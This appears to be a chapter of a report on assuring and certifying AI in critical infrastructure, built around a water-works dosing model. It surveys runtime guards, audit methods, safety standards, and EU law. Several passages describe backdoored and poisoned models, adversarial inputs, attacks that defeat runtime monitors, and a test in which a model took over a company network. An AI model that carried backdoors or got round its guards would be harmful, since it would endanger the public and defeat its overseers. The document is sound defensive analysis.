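*CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitors typically report only whether the system has broken a limit and give no probability of failure. To estimate a failure rate from a year without alarms, an assessor also needs to know what conditions the system met that year.

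*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common causes of failure and differences in the conditions each piece covers. For example, a vendor might add 20,000 simulated trials to 10,000 in the field and claim the 30,000 needed. If the vendor built the simulator from the same records it used to train the model, an error in those records would affect both, and the model's mistake would look correct in simulation.

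Tests of the model also omit parts of the system. Thapa and colleagues list five assurance criteria for critical infrastructure, including the time from detecting a problem to containing it. At the works, the calculation for the storage tank assumed that somebody would stop the pump within four hours, an assumption that only a drill with real operators can test.

### The argument for relying on the surrounding system

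If trials can't show that the model is reliable enough, the works can rely on it less. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) point out in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* that using AI to control a hazardous system doesn't necessarily require the AI itself to be safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) develop this into a general argument in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, drawing on their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They start from the principle that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs. Engineers can know this about conventional software, but not about a learned model. They argue that engineers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its output while it runs. The design should also have several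 layers, so that no single failure causes an accident.

They argue that trying to make the model itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and usually provides little credible assurance. They think this is also true of language models, because training can't remove huge numbers of defects that are each very rare. They want governments to regulate the deployed system in its setting as well as the model, and to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

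The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the works adds a guard that stops the water when chlorine is too low. A clean trial of 30,000 recommendations shows that the model makes at most about ten unsafe ones a year. If 3,000 clean tests show that the guard fails on fewer than 0.1% of demands, the combined rate is:

10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years

This takes 104 days and 3,000 tests of a simple device instead of 300 years. It assumes that the 30,000 trials are representative and independent, that staff find lasting faults in the guard quickly, and that the guard and the model don't fail for the same reason.

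### What guards can't do

Other researchers accept the approach but have found limits to what a guard can do. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. It proposes letting the monitor use the AI's output, which designers usually forbid, and derives conditions under which this stays safe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that separate research communities have developed monitors for different kinds of problem, so each method covers only part of the risk.

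The guard also needs accurate readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, notes that existing guarantees for imperfect monitors assume random errors with known characteristics. The errors an attacker introduces are neither random nor known in advance, so the calculation above does not hold if the guard and the model share a gateway.

A guard is also more likely to accept an unsafe proposal as the model makes more of them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives a formula for a guard that wrongly accepts each unsafe proposal with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, the errors are independent and the model makes 100 unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The works should therefore switch to the fallback after a few rejected doses instead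 of letting the model keep trying.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a task only AI can do may itself need AI. The PLC can easily reject a dose of 20 milligrams per litre, but no simple program can check whether the assistant's sentence about last Tuesday's trip test is true.

Their advice to stop trying to align AI models goes further than the argument supports. A more reliable model needs its guard less often, and in the test incidents of July 2026 the barriers around the agents were among the things that failed. But they are right to start with the guard for the dosing model. Engineers can test a dose limit and a trip thoroughly, and both can stay the same when the vendor sends a new model.

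### CEDAR-42001 and the limits of a management audit

A vendor may offer a certificate for its management system, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certification, instead of an assurance case. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. An auditor can confirm that the vendor has a procedure for approving updates without testing whether the procedure would catch a backdoor.

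*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to get more from such an audit. It divides the standard into 159 questions, and the assessor records whether the organisation meets each requirement. The method then adds to each answer the part of the system concerned, a score for how well established the practice is, a target that depends on the possible harm, and a recommended action.

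They tested the method on an invented robot company that had good emergency stops but managed its AI poorly; for example, nobody monitored the model's performance in service. The company met the requirement in 143 of the 159 questions (89.9%), but only 49 of those answers (34.3%) reached the method's "high assurance" category. Under four other ways of setting the threshold, that share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

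Surve and colleagues wrote the company's records and designed the scoring, so, as they acknowledge, these percentages are not evidence about real companies. Some gap was also likely from the start, because the high-assurance category depends on monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system, and an organisation can meet many of the standard's requirements without doing well on all three.

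They assigned 127 of the 159 questions to governance and only 32 to the sensors, communications, control and other parts of the system. So even a perfect audit would provide little direct evidence about whether the dosing model works.

Surve and colleagues also applied the method to the Cruise crash. They could answer only 51 questions from the public record, and 50 of the answers showed a failure to meet a requirement, which is unsurprising because accident reports describe what went wrong. The method still separated problems that an ordinary audit would rate as equally serious. Cruise's incomplete disclosure to regulators called for changes in management, while the decision to pull over called for changes to the control software.

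One analyst wrote the 159 questions, and nobody has tested whether different assessors would give the same scores. Until someone does, the method is best used to decide which technical tests to request. An assessor can get much of the same benefit by asking, for each procedure that passes the audit, which test shows that it works.

### Changes that reopen the case

An assurance case applies to the system that its authors examined, so it should list the changes that require a new review.

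| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| New model version | Tampering and misbehaviour branches, with a new acceptance test |
| River outside the tested range, or a new water source | Misbehaviour branch, with the model in observe-only mode |
| Replaced sensor or renamed tag | Integration branch |
| Patch to the serving software | Timing tests and reference inputs |
| New connection or account | Security branch, and whether the protections are still independent |
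| Fewer operators on a shift | Assumed response times |
| More authority for the model | The whole case |
| An incident or a newly published attack | Every claim that it contradicts |

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance* shows that owners can retrain or replace a model without revising the safety case if the guard's guarantee holds for any model output. For the storage tank, the argument that a small pump can't add more than 120 grams an hour doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid for every version. A worse model would make the plant use its fallback more often, but the pump still couldn't exceed that limit.

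For the main dose, part of the case still depends on the quality of the recommendations, so the works has to review that part every three months. It should also attach a measurement to each important assumption. For example, if more than one hand-tested sample a month differs from the sensor readings by over 0.2 milligrams per litre, the works should again review the assumption that the readings are accurate, even if nobody has reported a change.

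### How to recognise a weak case

An assessor can check whether the top claim is specific enough to test. No evidence could disprove "The AI is safe", because it doesn't specify a version, conditions or level of risk. The dates of the evidence are also worth checking, because a penetration test from March can't cover a connection that a contractor added in June.

A case with no unresolved doubts is suspicious. The assessor should ask its authors which doubt led them to change the design and which risks they accepted. If they can't name any, they probably looked only for evidence in their favour. The assessor can then propose a new doubt, such as a second forgotten modem, and check whether the case contains anything that would refute it.

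Assumptions need the same attention. If the case assumes that operators test the water every eight hours, the assessor should read last month's log, including the weekends, and ask the night shift how they do the test. An assessor can trace one important claim back to the original record in an afternoon, and may learn more from it than from the document's summary.

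## Meeting certification and legal requirements

An assurance case can persuade the managers of the water works, but an insurer or regulator may want a finding from someone who did not help write the case. Certification is a finding by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Some laws require certification, while others let the manufacturer declare that its own product complies. When the vendor of the dosing model sends a certificate, the works has to check what it covers and who did the assessment.

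### What a certificate covers

| What the certifier or auditor examines | Example | What remains unproved about the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A controller that meets the security requirements of IEC 62443-4-2 | Whether the works installed the controller correctly, and whether the model's doses are safe |
| A development process | The vendor's secure development procedures, under IEC 62443-4-1 | Whether version 12 contains a backdoor or a mistake |
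| An organisation | The vendor's management of AI, under ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether any particular model works |
| An operator's site | A control centre that meets the North American grid rules | How the vendor trained the model |

Organisations that write standards usually leave certification to others. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, independent bodies attest conformity because IEC does not provide that service. The reliability of an "IEC certificate" therefore depends on the company that issued it.

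The works should ask for the whole certificate, including the exact product version and the conditions of use. If it names version 9 of the serving software but the server runs version 12, the certificate may no longer apply.

### Why learned models don't fit IEC 61508

When a vendor advertises a SIL 2 product, it usually means that a certifier has checked the product against IEC 61508. The level depends partly on a calculated failure rate for hardware, and mostly on how it was developed for software. IEC's draft acknowledges that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, such as design errors, but it still lets a manufacturer that has met all the requirements claim the target failure rate for a safety function.

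This is reasonable only if the required methods find the errors that matter, and engineers devised those methods for programs that people write. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes how learned models differ from conventional software. People design conventional software so that others can understand it, and they can trace the source code to the functions it has to perform. The training process produces the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design in the same way.

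Suppose a requirement for the water works sets a minimum dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre. An assessor can find the line in the PLC's program that enforces it. If the dosing model is a neural network with 5,000 weights, no single weight enforces the minimum, and changing one weight may affect every dose.

Test coverage has a similar problem. Testers of conventional software measure how much of a program their tests have run, because a line that no test has run may contain an undetected error. But a simple neural network performs the same multiplications for every input, so one test at 10 degrees runs all of its code while showing almost nothing about the dose at 20 degrees.

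The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little help with certifying AI. It mentions AI as a way for software to correct faults, and recommends against this for SIL 2 and above. The 2025 draft of the third edition uses the technology classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469. Its general requirements apply to Class I software, and to Class II only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. They don't cover Class III software, but a note allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise SIL 2 hardware even though nobody can verify the neural network running on it.

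The draft software part is less clear. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, also lists Class III in its scope but does not explain how a developer could comply. An assessor should check the published text before relying on this.

The third edition is nearly finished. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the general part as in development. The software part is at the same stage and includes new requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work (IEC, 2026). Neither part sets requirements for dealing with attackers beyond the hazard and risk analysis, so engineers have to get those from IEC 62443 or a similar standard.

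### The missing requirements for Class II

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to fill the gap for learned models. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. A joint group from the international committees for AI and functional safety is writing all three parts, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool.

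The series is still in draft. The comment period on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. If IEC publishes its third edition before the series is final, Class II software will depend on a draft. A certifier could still assess such a model against that draft, but the works should treat the result as expert opinion rather than proof of compliance.

The series will not replace a security assessment either, because Part 2 includes only general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. This limit matters less for the trip at the water works, because the trip contains no AI and a certifier can assess it by existing methods.

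### Security certificates for industrial products

IEC 62443 Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops products, Part 4-2 covers the security functions of a component, and Part 3-3 covers those of a complete system. Part 2-4 applies to the companies that install and maintain the system, and Part 2-1 covers the owner's security programme. A vendor with a Part 4-1 certificate has shown that it has procedures for tasks such as analysing threats, testing security and handling reported flaws.

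Parts 4-1 and 4-2 are useful against ordinary weaknesses. A competent assessor under Part 4-1 would probably question a vendor that protects every robot's updates with the same hard-coded key. Part 4-2 includes software authenticity checks, which help against an altered model file.

But the standard does not test whether a model learned the right thing. The model with the warm-water backdoor would still pass a signature check, and a certified server would still accept a plausible flow reading in the wrong unit.

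### The North American grid rules

IEC 62443 is usually voluntary for water works, but operators of North America's high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Auditors check the operators, who can face large fines if they don't comply.

The rules cover equipment whose loss or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool that recommends switching actions in a control room could be covered. A tool that predicts which transformer will need repair next year probably wouldn't be, although an attacker might still use its network connection to reach more important equipment.

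Requirements are stricter for equipment with a higher potential impact. Operators of the more important systems must control remote access, record each system's approved configuration, manage risks from suppliers, and verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so. These duties would expose some forms of tampering with a model, such as a substituted file.

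However, the rules weren't written for learned models and don't specifically require an operator to record a model's weights as part of the approved configuration. An operator could record the version of the serving software and leave out the model. An auditor also wouldn't ask whether the model recommends sensible switching actions.

### Road vehicles

Vehicle makers have separate documents for safety and security. Among the safety documents, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken, which is a common problem with cameras and other complex sensors. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with the other two. They assign safety requirements to the AI system, develop it, and revise the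 surrounding design if the AI system can't meet the requirements.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the sources of those requirements, including what the function has to do, the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, a definition of the inputs the model may encounter, and weaknesses found in operation. For the Uber car in Tempe, the definition of inputs should have included people crossing away from a crosswalk. If the model could not classify them reliably, engineers would have had to change the software around it, for example to keep a person's earlier positions when the model changed that person's label.

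ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary and may change soon. ISO (2026) lists proposals from February for new documents with the same number, with Part 1 covering concepts and Part 2 covering general requirements.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how a manufacturer analyses cybersecurity threats and manages them over a vehicle's life. UN Regulation 155 legally requires a similar approach in the countries that apply it, including EU members. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity for up to three years. It then approves each vehicle type after checking that the manufacturer identified the risks and tested the vehicle's protections. UN Regulation 156 does the same for software updates.

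A manufacturer could pass all these checks and still sell a car that misreads a poster as a 5 km/h speed limit, because Regulation 155 doesn't set a minimum success rate against adversarial inputs. The approval authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's tests were good enough. The United States doesn't use these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator relies heavily on recalls such as Cruise's.

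### Aviation

Aviation's first standard for learned models, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unpublished. The committee writing it began work in 2019. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of publishing in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

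The August 2025 draft covered only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and it did not allow the model to keep learning in service. In aircraft, it applied only up to development assurance level C, on a scale from A (the most demanding) to E, so developers couldn't use it for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

The draft makes such a model manageable by treating it and its data processing as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. Engineers set performance and data quality requirements for the unit, then integrate it with conventional software under existing standards. They still have to analyse the hazards of the whole aircraft system.

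SAE International and EUROCAE put information security outside the scope of the first issue of ED-324. The draft also treats failures of the supporting hardware as random, which doesn't describe an attacker who uses Rowhammer to flip a chosen bit. Developers would need aviation's separate security standards to address such attacks. The committee is also drafting a report on security concerns specific to AI, due on the same day as ED-324.

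EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, is writing its own rules for AI. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Proposals aren't binding, so manufacturers still have to agree with the regulator on how to certify each system.

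### When the EU's AI Act applies to a water works

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Using AI does not by itself subject a water works to the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, an explanatory recital describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

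An AI system that closes the outlet when chlorine is too low would clearly qualify, while one that forecasts when to order chlorine would not. The dosing model is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger people, especially since no trip guards against underdosing. But it only recommends a dose, and the vendor could argue that choosing doses doesn't directly protect anyone.

The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on classification. The works should ask the vendor for a written classification and compare it with the final guidelines.

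The vendor has a commercial reason to describe the model as a tool for saving chlorine. If the works uses it to protect the public from underdosing, the works may have changed the model's intended purpose and become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The same could happen if the works relied on the assistant to decide whether the trip needs a test.

The Act doesn't normally require an outside certifier, even for a high-risk system of this kind. The provider assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The works, as the user, has to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and appoint competent people to oversee it.

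### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can include backup and fail-safe plans. A system that keeps learning also needs protection against feedback loops, which can occur when, for example, a dosing model trains on its own recommendations.

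The cybersecurity paragraph is unusual because it names attacks on models. Where appropriate, the provider has to prevent, detect and respond to:

- poisoned training data, such as the edited records of warm water
- poisoned components, such as a pre-trained model with a backdoor
- inputs designed to cause a mistake
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The article sets no success rate for any of these. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into technical requirements, and their delays were a main reason for postponing the deadlines.

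*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, delayed the start of high-risk duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in certain products that already have EU safety rules, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, which are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and avoid major redesigns.

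### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies to the dosing model whether or not the model is high-risk. Manufacturers have to assess cybersecurity risks, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, list software components, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

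Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of its products has had 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties for critical infrastructure. These later duties generally don't cover products sold before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them, so the old dosing PLC may never have to comply with them, although the reporting duty does cover older products.

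The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap on cybersecurity. If a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act is also a high-risk AI system, meeting that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers it. It doesn't count for the accuracy or robustness parts. The manufacturer's risk assessment also has to consider attacks specific to AI, so a scan for open ports would not be enough.

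The assistant is different because the works receives no copy of it. The Cyber Resilience Act covers a cloud service when a product needs that service to perform one of its functions. If the supplier sells the assistant purely as an online service, the works may have to rely on its contract with the supplier and on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services. If the works is large enough, NIS2 also applies to it directly and requires it to manage its own and its suppliers' security risks and report significant incidents.

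### ETSI's baseline for AI security

The European standards body ETSI published a more specific list of 13 principles, running from design to disposal, in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. Developers and operators have to analyse threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection, protect models and training data, document where both came from, test models before release and monitor their behaviour afterwards. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

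This is more useful to the water works than a general management certificate, because each provision leads to a concrete question for the vendor, such as how it would discover an edited training record or whether it logs changes to the assistant's instructions.

However, the baseline is written for AI systems in general and leaves out most of what is specific to OT. It doesn't define a safe physical state, set a deadline for a control command or address whether a trip is independent. It has no test for a frozen sensor or a wrong unit. Its advice to keep systems updated doesn't cover when a plant that runs day and night can stop for an update. An engineer should therefore use the baseline for the model and IEC 62443 for the plant around it.

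### How each regime treats retraining and updates

Retraining the model may change every dose, while a security patch to the serving software should leave the doses unchanged but may be urgent.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Retrained model | Security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current; third edition not yet published | Engineers analyse the effects and repeat the affected stages | Same procedure |
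| IEC 62443 | Published; usually voluntary | No rule specific to models | The supplier tests and delivers it; the owner plans its installation |
| NERC CIP | Mandatory for covered grid operators | A configuration change if the operator has recorded the model | For covered systems, a review at least every 35 days, then 35 days to install it or plan other protection |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published; voluntary | Engineers revisit the safety argument | Handled with vehicle security standards |
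| UN Regulation 156 | Mandatory where countries apply it | The manufacturer checks whether it affects an approved function and, if so, asks the authority | Same check |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | New software that has to qualify again | Security outside the first issue |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed | New assessment after a substantial modification | Same test |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force | New assessment if it substantially modifies the product | Prompt and usually free; separate from new features where feasible |
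| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; voluntary | Developers test a major update as a new version | Developers supply it and tell users |

UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates, contains requirements that a plant could adopt. The manufacturer has to protect updates against alteration, identify which software versions are relevant to an approval, and make sure a failed update leaves the vehicle with its previous version or in a safe state.

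Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance, or one that changes the intended purpose. A vendor can therefore include a plan for retraining in that assessment. For the dosing model, the plan could fix the four inputs, the network structure, the training method and the acceptance thresholds. Version 13 would be covered by the plan if only the weights changed and the model passed every test. Adding a fifth input or using the model on a new river would not be covered.

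A poisoned version could also look like planned retraining. Planned retraining doesn't need a new legal assessment, but the works still has to run the full acceptance procedure each time.

### The route for the water works

The table assumes that the works is in the EU, that NIS2 covers it, and that the vendor classes the dosing model as high-risk. "Yes" means the requirement makes somebody address the cause, though they may not succeed.

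| Requirement | Who must act | Evidence | Weak security | Tampering | Integration faults | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, for the trip | Its manufacturer and the works | SIL calculation, regular tests, independent assessment | Only in the hazard analysis | Only in the hazard analysis | Yes, for the trip | Limits overdosing |
| IEC 62443, for products and site | Vendor, installer and works | Certificates by version, zones, security tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
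| NIS2 | Works | Risk measures, supplier checks, incident reports | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor | Declaration, list of components, support period | Yes | Partly | Default settings only | No |
| AI Act | Vendor, and works as user | Technical file, accuracy figures, instructions, logs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223, by contract | Vendor and works | Threat analysis, data history, test results | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly |

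If the vendor successfully argues that the model isn't high-risk, most of the requirements in the AI Act row would no longer apply. Nothing else in the table would then require anyone to show that the recommended doses are accurate. The works should therefore put the accuracy figures, tests and logs from that row into the contract however the model is classified. This also protects the works if the vendor uses the grace period.

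The laws cover integration faults least well. They require suitable instructions and risk management, but none requires a technician to test the replacement probe in water of a known temperature. The works can meet every requirement in the table and still miss the Fahrenheit error unless its own commissioning procedure includes that test.

The works should start with the vendor's intended purpose, because the AI Act classification depends on it. It can then ask for certificates that match the installed versions and write the update plan into the contract. It should get an independent assessment of the trip now, since the standards already exist and the postponed dates don't affect it.

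### The case for stricter certification

Vendors know more about their products than buyers do, and a buyer may discover a weakness only after an attack. Unitree's customers could not have seen from the outside that every robot accepted the same key. A required inspection of the hardware and code might have found the shared key before the robots were sold.

Certification also lets buyers share the cost of an assessment. If an independent assessment of the dosing model costs €200,000 and the 100 water works that use the model split the cost equally, each pays €2,000. Few small utilities could do comparable work for that price. A flaw in a shared model can also affect all 100 sites on the same day, so the assessment has a wider public benefit that no single buyer pays for.

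Supporters of outside assessment can point out that the AI Act lets the provider of a critical infrastructure system assess its own system. The provider decides whether the model is a safety component, chooses the tests and signs the declaration. An outside assessor would have less to lose from an unfavourable result, although vendors usually pay their certifiers.

### The case that certification freezes systems

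The opposing argument is that a certificate covers a fixed version of a system, but keeping the system secure requires changing it. Suppose a vendor retrains its dosing model four times a year and issues a security patch every month. If a certifier needs eight weeks to assess each change, the 16 changes would require 128 weeks of work a year. The vendor would have to pay several assessment teams, combine changes or leave known flaws unpatched.

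Attackers can strike before a patch has been approved and installed. The grid rules can allow operators up to 70 days to install a patch after its release, and longer if they have a plan to protect the system in another way. In AISI's test, one model typically took control of a company's network in less than a day. Operators can install patches faster than the rules require, but a costly approval process gives them a reason not to.

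Standards can also lock in old assumptions. IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508 in 2010, before neural networks became common in industry, and the third is only now nearing publication. The aviation committee has spent seven years on a first standard that leaves out security and several kinds of machine learning. A manufacturer that designs to meet current standards may neglect attacks they don't yet cover.

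This objection is strong against recertifying the whole system after every change, but much weaker against certifying the parts that rarely change. The trip, the dose limits in the PLC and the mechanism that checks updates can stay the same while the vendor replaces the model, so strict independent assessment suits them. For the model, an assessor could approve the retraining plan and later inspect a sample of versions, while the works tests every version.

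Urgent patches need a faster process, with testing first and the assessor's review afterwards. The water works can use its seasonal dose table in the meantime. A robot that can't work without its model has no such fallback, so its manufacturer has to agree on an emergency procedure with the certifier before the first flaw is found.
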